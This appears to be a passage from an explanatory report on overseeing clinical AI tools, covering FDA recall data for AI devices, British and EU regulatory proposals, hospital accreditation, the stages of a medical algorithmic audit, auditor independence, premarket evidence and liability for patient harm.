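Lee and colleagues checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had at least one recall. They counted each pairing of a recall number and a device as one event, for a total of 182 events. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these, and a delay or loss of function for 44.

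The most quoted result is that 43.4% of recalls came within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues describe as about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. This figure is a share of recall events, not of devices, and it depends on how long the devices had been on sale. Most AI devices are new, and one cleared in early 2024 could have been recalled only in its first year, which weakens the comparison with older kinds of device.

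A survival analysis handles this better because it accounts for how long each device had been on the market. It estimated that 3.4% of devices have a first recall within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. About two-fifths of the first recalls in a five-year period therefore come in the first year, compared with a fifth if the risk were constant. So AI devices that are recalled do seem to be recalled early, though most never are.

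Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall of devices with it (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). If 4% of devices with reported validation were recalled, an odds ratio of 2.8 would mean that about 10% of those without it were. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of recall of other devices (interval 2.4 to 14.6).

Testing on patients might have prevented some of the recalls, but the data can't establish that, because nobody assigned devices at random to be tested or not, and the tested and untested devices probably differ in other ways. About a quarter of the devices that Siontis and colleagues examined were physical machines with AI inside. A scanner with an AI feature may need no clinical study of that feature, and it can also have faults that an app can't. In the recall data, 27 of the 182 events involved physical or biochemical hazards,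 which are unlikely to come from an algorithm. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the year of clearance, the medical specialty and the type of company, but not for whether a product was a machine or how many customers used it.

Sales matter because somebody has to notice a fault before it can lead to a recall. Listed companies made 53.2% of the devices and 98.7% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press such companies to launch early. These companies may also have more customers to find faults and more staff to handle complaints. If a small company's program missed one tumour in five at three hospitals that never checked, these data would show no recalls for that company.

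The classification of studies is also uncertain because it comes from public summaries. A company that tested its device but didn't say so counts as not having tested it. Ren and colleagues reported in June 2026 that missing study information was linked to recall among 903 devices, but their analysis has the same limitation. Poor disclosure might be associated with poor testing, careless manufacturing, or neither.

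Even the number of recalled devices is uncertain. Siontis and colleagues found 43 among 903 devices, while Lee and colleagues found 60 among 950 about three months later. The 47 extra devices can hardly explain 17 more recalled devices, so the two teams probably matched devices to recalls differently. Comparing only software with similar sales, and matching it to recalls in the same way, would better test whether early studies prevent recalls.

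### Staged approval in Britain, and the European rules

In September 2025 the British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up an independent National Commission to advise on AI in healthcare, which reported a year later. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the commission's central proposal to learner drivers' L-plates. A new model would first be used under close supervision and tight limits, and would receive fuller authorisation if it performed well. Monitoring would continue as long as the product was in use.

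A new program for reading chest X-rays might start in five hospitals, where a radiologist reads every image before seeing the program's result. After six months the MHRA would have thousands of comparisons from ordinary patients, and could widen the authorisation, prolong the trial period or end it. HTN reports that the first hospitals would be those that can show they are ready for AI. That is sensible for safety, but a program that works in five well-staffed hospitals may do worse in a sixth with old scanners and nobody to monitor its results.

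The Commission also wants the public to be able to look up safety information, including adverse incidents, for a named device. Patients affected by the cost-based algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had no such record to consult. Other recommendations cover contracts that set out the duties of maker and hospital, fines for makers that break the law, and redress for patients whose care falls below a reasonable standard.

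The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). It has promised to act, but existing regulations apply until they are changed. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale needed.

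HTN reports that 73% of those who responded to the Commission's call for evidence disagreed that the current framework ensures safety and performance, and 61% thought the requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures don't measure opinion in the country at large.

The MHRA's AI Airlock is a regulatory sandbox, where companies and the regulator work through a product's difficulties under supervision. GMJ News' *UK medicines regulator completes second phase of AI sandbox* (2026) dates the second phase from April 2025 to May 2026. Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports that applications for a third phase, focused on monitoring after sale, opened on the day of the government's response. The Airlock tests the rules as much as the products, by finding where regulations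 written for scanners and implants don't fit software that changes. Hospitals shouldn't treat a company's participation as certification that its product works.

In the European Union, a maker of higher-risk devices must satisfy a notified body, an organisation that national authorities have designated to check that devices comply with the law. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs this check. The maker chooses and pays the notified body, which creates some of the same conflicts of interest as a private audit, although the authorities can withdraw the body's designation. Makers must also supply a clinical evaluation, which may rely on existing data.

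The EU's AI Act of 2024 added duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, which were to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028. A month later it proposed exempting medical devices from most of the act's direct requirements, arguing that makers shouldn't have to satisfy two overlapping sets of rules. The effect on patients would depend on whether the medical device rules absorbed the act's duties.

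### Accreditation

Accreditors examine organisations. URAC, an American nonprofit, runs an accreditation programme for companies and health providers that develop or use AI. In *Under the Microscope*, Gaikwad (2026) describes going through the programme and says it "ensures trustworthy AI governance." An accreditor can establish that an organisation has sound procedures and that staff follow them during the review. The claim that accreditation ensures good governance goes much further, and it comes from an organisation with an interest in the value of its own certificate.

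The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, has far more influence. Hospitals can use this accreditation to qualify for payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, so losing it would threaten a large part of their income. In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI issued guidance on the responsible use of AI, covering governance, privacy, data security, quality monitoring, safety event reporting, risk and bias assessment, and training. But the guidance is voluntary, and the two organisations planned to make the certification based on it voluntary too, so a hospital would not lose its Medicare payments for ignoring the guidance.

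Both schemes mainly assess procedures. At the example hospital, a reviewer following the guidance would ask whether anyone monitors the sepsis alert and who can pause it. The hospital could show its table of limits, Hallam's job description and her written reasons for leaving the alert on after a bad month. The reviewer would probably be satisfied, but nobody would have asked whether 17 alerts for each early warning is a good use of nurses' time, or whether the vendor's next version is worse.

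Requiring procedures can still help. A rule requiring local validation, for example, would have given hospitals a fair chance of catching the weakness of Epic's first sepsis model. But a certificate is only indirect evidence, because a hospital could earn it whether or not its alert works. Accreditors could get more direct evidence in an afternoon by picking three tools at random from the hospital's inventory, asking for last month's figures on each, and checking what staff did when a figure passed its limit. A hospital that had an excellent policy but had never calculated these figures would fail the check.

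### The steps of a medical audit

An audit of a particular tool goes deeper. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapted a method from the technology industry to clinical AI. Co-author Alastair Denniston later chaired the British Commission. The method has five stages and a follow-up, which the sepsis alert can illustrate.

During **scoping**, the auditor establishes what the tool is for, who uses it and what harm it could do. The hospital bought the alert to find sepsis before the staff do, so the auditor will check whether its warnings come early, not just whether they match the final diagnosis. This stage could have exposed the flaw in the cost-based algorithm, which was meant to find sick patients but predicted spending.

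**Mapping.** The auditor follows the tool through the clinical pathway, from the blood sample to the nurse at the bedside, and lists what could go wrong at each point. Engineers often rank such faults by scoring each for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplying the three scores. On scales of 1 to 10, a missed case caused by a late blood result might score 9 × 4 × 8 = 288, and a false alarm 2 × 9 × 2 = 36. Because the scores are judgements, a small difference such as 288 against 270 isn't meaningful, but the auditor can use a large one such as 288 against 36 to decide where to begin.

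The auditor collects the statement of intended use, descriptions of the training data, earlier evaluations, the model's past scores and, if possible, the model itself. The auditor can also learn from gaps in the records before running any tests, such as when the vendor can't say which patients it trained the model on.

Liu and colleagues suggest three ways for auditors to test a tool. Exploratory error analysis means reading the cases the tool got wrong and looking for a pattern. Subgroup testing means measuring performance separately for groups such as older patients or those on a surgical ward. Adversarial testing means trying to make the tool fail, for instance by delaying a laboratory result by an hour or entering a weight in pounds where the model expects kilograms.

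**Reflection and follow-up.** The auditor, developer and clinicians decide what to change. The developer might retrain the model, while the hospital might exclude a ward from the alert. The auditor then writes a report and sets a date for the next audit.

In a companion study, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) audited a program that finds hip fractures on X-rays and found problems that its accuracy figure did not show. Its AUC was 0.98 on patients from another hospital, but the threshold chosen at the first hospital performed very differently there, and the program made more errors in patients with abnormal bones, such as those with Paget's disease. Neither fault would have ruled the program out, because a hospital that knows about them can reset the threshold and tell radiologists which patients' X-rays to read with extra care.

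Liu and colleagues intended users and developers to share responsibility for the method, but a hospital or a vendor can carry it out alone. An audit's independence depends on who does it and on what terms.

### Access, pay and conflicts of interest

An outside auditor needs information about the model from the vendor and patients' records from the hospital, and either may have reasons not to share. Obermeyer and colleagues could expose the flaw in the cost-based algorithm because they had both the model information and the records.

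Mount Sinai researchers tested ChatGPT Health as any customer could use it and published their findings without OpenAI's permission, but they couldn't look inside it to find the cause of its errors. By contrast, an auditor with full access has usually signed an agreement to get it, and may have to let the company remove material before publication, as METR did at Anthropic.

When a vendor picks and pays its auditor, the auditor knows it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. Even honest auditors can soften their findings without noticing, by accepting a definition of sepsis that favors the vendor or describing a serious fault as an opportunity for improvement.

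Several arrangements would make auditors less financially dependent on the vendors they audit. A regulator could assign auditors from a list and cover their fees with a levy on all vendors. The contract could fix the fee and the right to publish before the work begins, and the auditor could be barred from selling advice to the same company. These measures cost money, and some conflicts of interest would remain because the field is small and most people who understand a tool well enough to audit it have worked with companies like the one that made it.

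Such interests are common and not always improper. Tinglong Dai, corresponding author on the recall study by Lee and colleagues, disclosed unpaid research collaborations with a company that makes diagnostic AI. In the MHRA announcement, the head of Newton's Tree, a company that monitors AI in NHS hospitals, praises continuous monitoring. The company may well be right that performance can change after installation, which hospital studies support, but it would also gain customers if monitoring became compulsory.

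### More evidence before sale, or less review

Based on their recall data, Lee and colleagues propose either requiring prospective evaluation before sale or issuing clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. By contrast, Harrison.ai, which makes software for reading medical scans, has petitioned the FDA to exempt several types of radiology software from 510(k) review when the maker already holds a clearance for the same type and monitors the new product after sale.

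The petition has a reasonable argument behind it. If a company has already taken one program for detecting lung nodules through review, reviewing its next one may repeat much of the work while patients who could benefit wait. The FDA's reviewers could instead spend that time on unfamiliar products or on faults that appear in use. Since 510(k) seldom involves new patients, dropping it for some products would lose less evidence than people may suppose.

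But a company's earlier clearance is more evidence about the company than about its new model. Epic's second sepsis model was better than its first, but a regulator could not have known that without testing it. An exemption also relies on monitoring that many hospitals don't do. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Reducing review before sale is much easier to defend if monitoring afterwards is compulsory and somebody checks it.

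A prospective evaluation can be done without a vast trial. Suppose a maker believes its program finds 90% of unexpected clots in the lungs, and the regulator wants to measure that rate to within 5 percentage points. That takes about 138 patients with clots. If 3% of scans show one, the maker needs around 4,600 scans, which ten hospitals each doing 20 such scans a day would produce in just over three weeks. The main expense would be having radiologists read every scan without the program's help. The study would measure how well the program detects clots under current conditions. Showing that it reduces deaths would take far more patients, as the calculations for the Kenyan trial suggest, and requiring such proof for every program would keep most of them off the market.

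An expiring clearance would let a company sell first and collect those scans from its customers. A device now stays on sale until someone gathers evidence against it. With an end date, it would leave the market unless someone gathered evidence in its favour, which the maker has the money and motive to do. But regulators might not enforce the date. When the FDA has approved drugs early on preliminary evidence, makers have often been late with the confirming trials, and the agency has hesitated to withdraw drugs that doctors were already prescribing. Devices would be similarly hard to withdraw, because hospitals that had stopped practising the older checks would press for an extension.

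The Chamber of Commerce warns that a poorly designed framework could delay useful tools and discourage investment. These harms are real but harder to see than a recall, because nobody files a report on a patient who would have benefited from a program still awaiting review. How large they are depends on how many of the delayed programs help patients, which the missing studies would have established. The argument for speed seems stronger for low-risk tools, but three weeks of scans is a modest requirement for a program whose mistakes staff are unlikely to catch.

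There is also disagreement about who should produce the evidence. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors are lobbying the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. Developers do know their models best, but they don't know how a particular hospital's laboratory delays affect an alert, or that its nurses have begun to ignore it. A rule that made developers do all the monitoring would therefore miss faults that only the hospital can see.

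### From a finding to a consequence

Suppose a patient at the example hospital dies of sepsis after the alert did not go off. If the alert is a medical device and may have contributed to the death, US rules require the hospital to report it to the FDA and the maker. The maker must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. If the software falls outside the device rules, neither requirement applies, and the hospital's incident review may be the only record.

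Reports often contain too little detail. Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports to the FDA about devices with AI. They judged that AI might have played a part in 108, and they couldn't tell in another 148. A report that gives the model's version, its score for the patient and when staff saw that score would be far more useful than one recording that the software "did not alert". The British Commission recommends that makers report regularly on performance. It also recommends improving the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and professionals report suspected problems with medicines and devices.

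Enough reports can lead to a recall. The FDA can order one, but the maker usually starts it. Recalls can be slow to close. Of the 182 recall events that Lee and colleagues counted, 108 were still unresolved at the end of the study, 20 of them after more than three years. The maker may have corrected most copies without finishing the formalities, so an open recall doesn't prove that hospitals were still using a faulty product. But because a recall can stay open for years, a hospital shouldn't wait for the regulator to close it before deciding whether to pause its own copy.

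Liability is the consequence that developers, hospitals and doctors argue about most. The American Medical Association's (AMA) framework for dividing responsibility for clinical AI dates from 29 October 2026. Vaidya reports that its premise is that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard between AI and patient harm when much of how the AI was built and installed is outside their control. In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that it also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance, and wants hospitals and others that require the use of a tool to be held responsible for the resulting errors.

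The association's case has some merit, although it represents doctors and so could be expected to favour rules that move liability elsewhere. A doctor can't tell that an AI recommendation rests on an outdated diagnosis or incomplete laboratory results if the screen doesn't show the data behind it. Experiments on automation bias suggest that doctors miss many errors even when they are free to disagree, so the threat of lawsuits may do more to punish doctors than to prevent errors. A developer can correct a fault once for every hospital. But a doctor who could never be liable for following the software would have less reason to question it.

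Much would depend on the meaning of "as intended". Vendors commonly state that their product only supports a decision and that the clinician must make it. If the intended use includes checking the advice, a doctor who accepted bad advice has arguably not used the product as intended, and would lose the protection in the cases for which the association wants it. According to Bettelheim, the developer of software that screened for heart abnormalities escaped liability in a wrongful-death case in Alabama because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A legislature that wanted to help doctors would have to specify whether such a clause is part of the intended use.

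Contracts can also shift the cost to another party after a court has assigned it. An indemnification clause obliges one party to pay the other's legal losses, so a hospital that signed the vendor's standard terms might have to pay for the vendor's mistake. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA's framework targets these clauses. The British Commission proposes that contracts state each side's risk controls, which would address the same problem before anyone is hurt.

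Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that American courts are increasingly finding companies responsible for what their AI systems do. Proving fault inside an opaque model remains difficult, so the earlier reviews become evidence. In the sepsis case, the vendor's disclosure might show that it knew the model missed surgical patients. The monitoring figures might show that detection had been below its limit for two months, and Hallam's note might explain why she left the alert on. Or the log might show that the alert had sounded and a nurse had dismissed it. Each would point to a different defendant. Because these records can be used in court, lawyers may advise a hospital to write less down. A law that kept honest safety reviews out of court would encourage better records but make it harder for the family to prove its case.

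Compulsory insurance could also help auditors gain access to vendors. An insurer that had to pay for a vendor's errors would want to know how the tool had performed before setting a premium, and could refuse to cover a company that wouldn't admit an auditor. But the insurer might keep the findings to itself, so patients and other hospitals would learn of them only if the policy or the law required publication.
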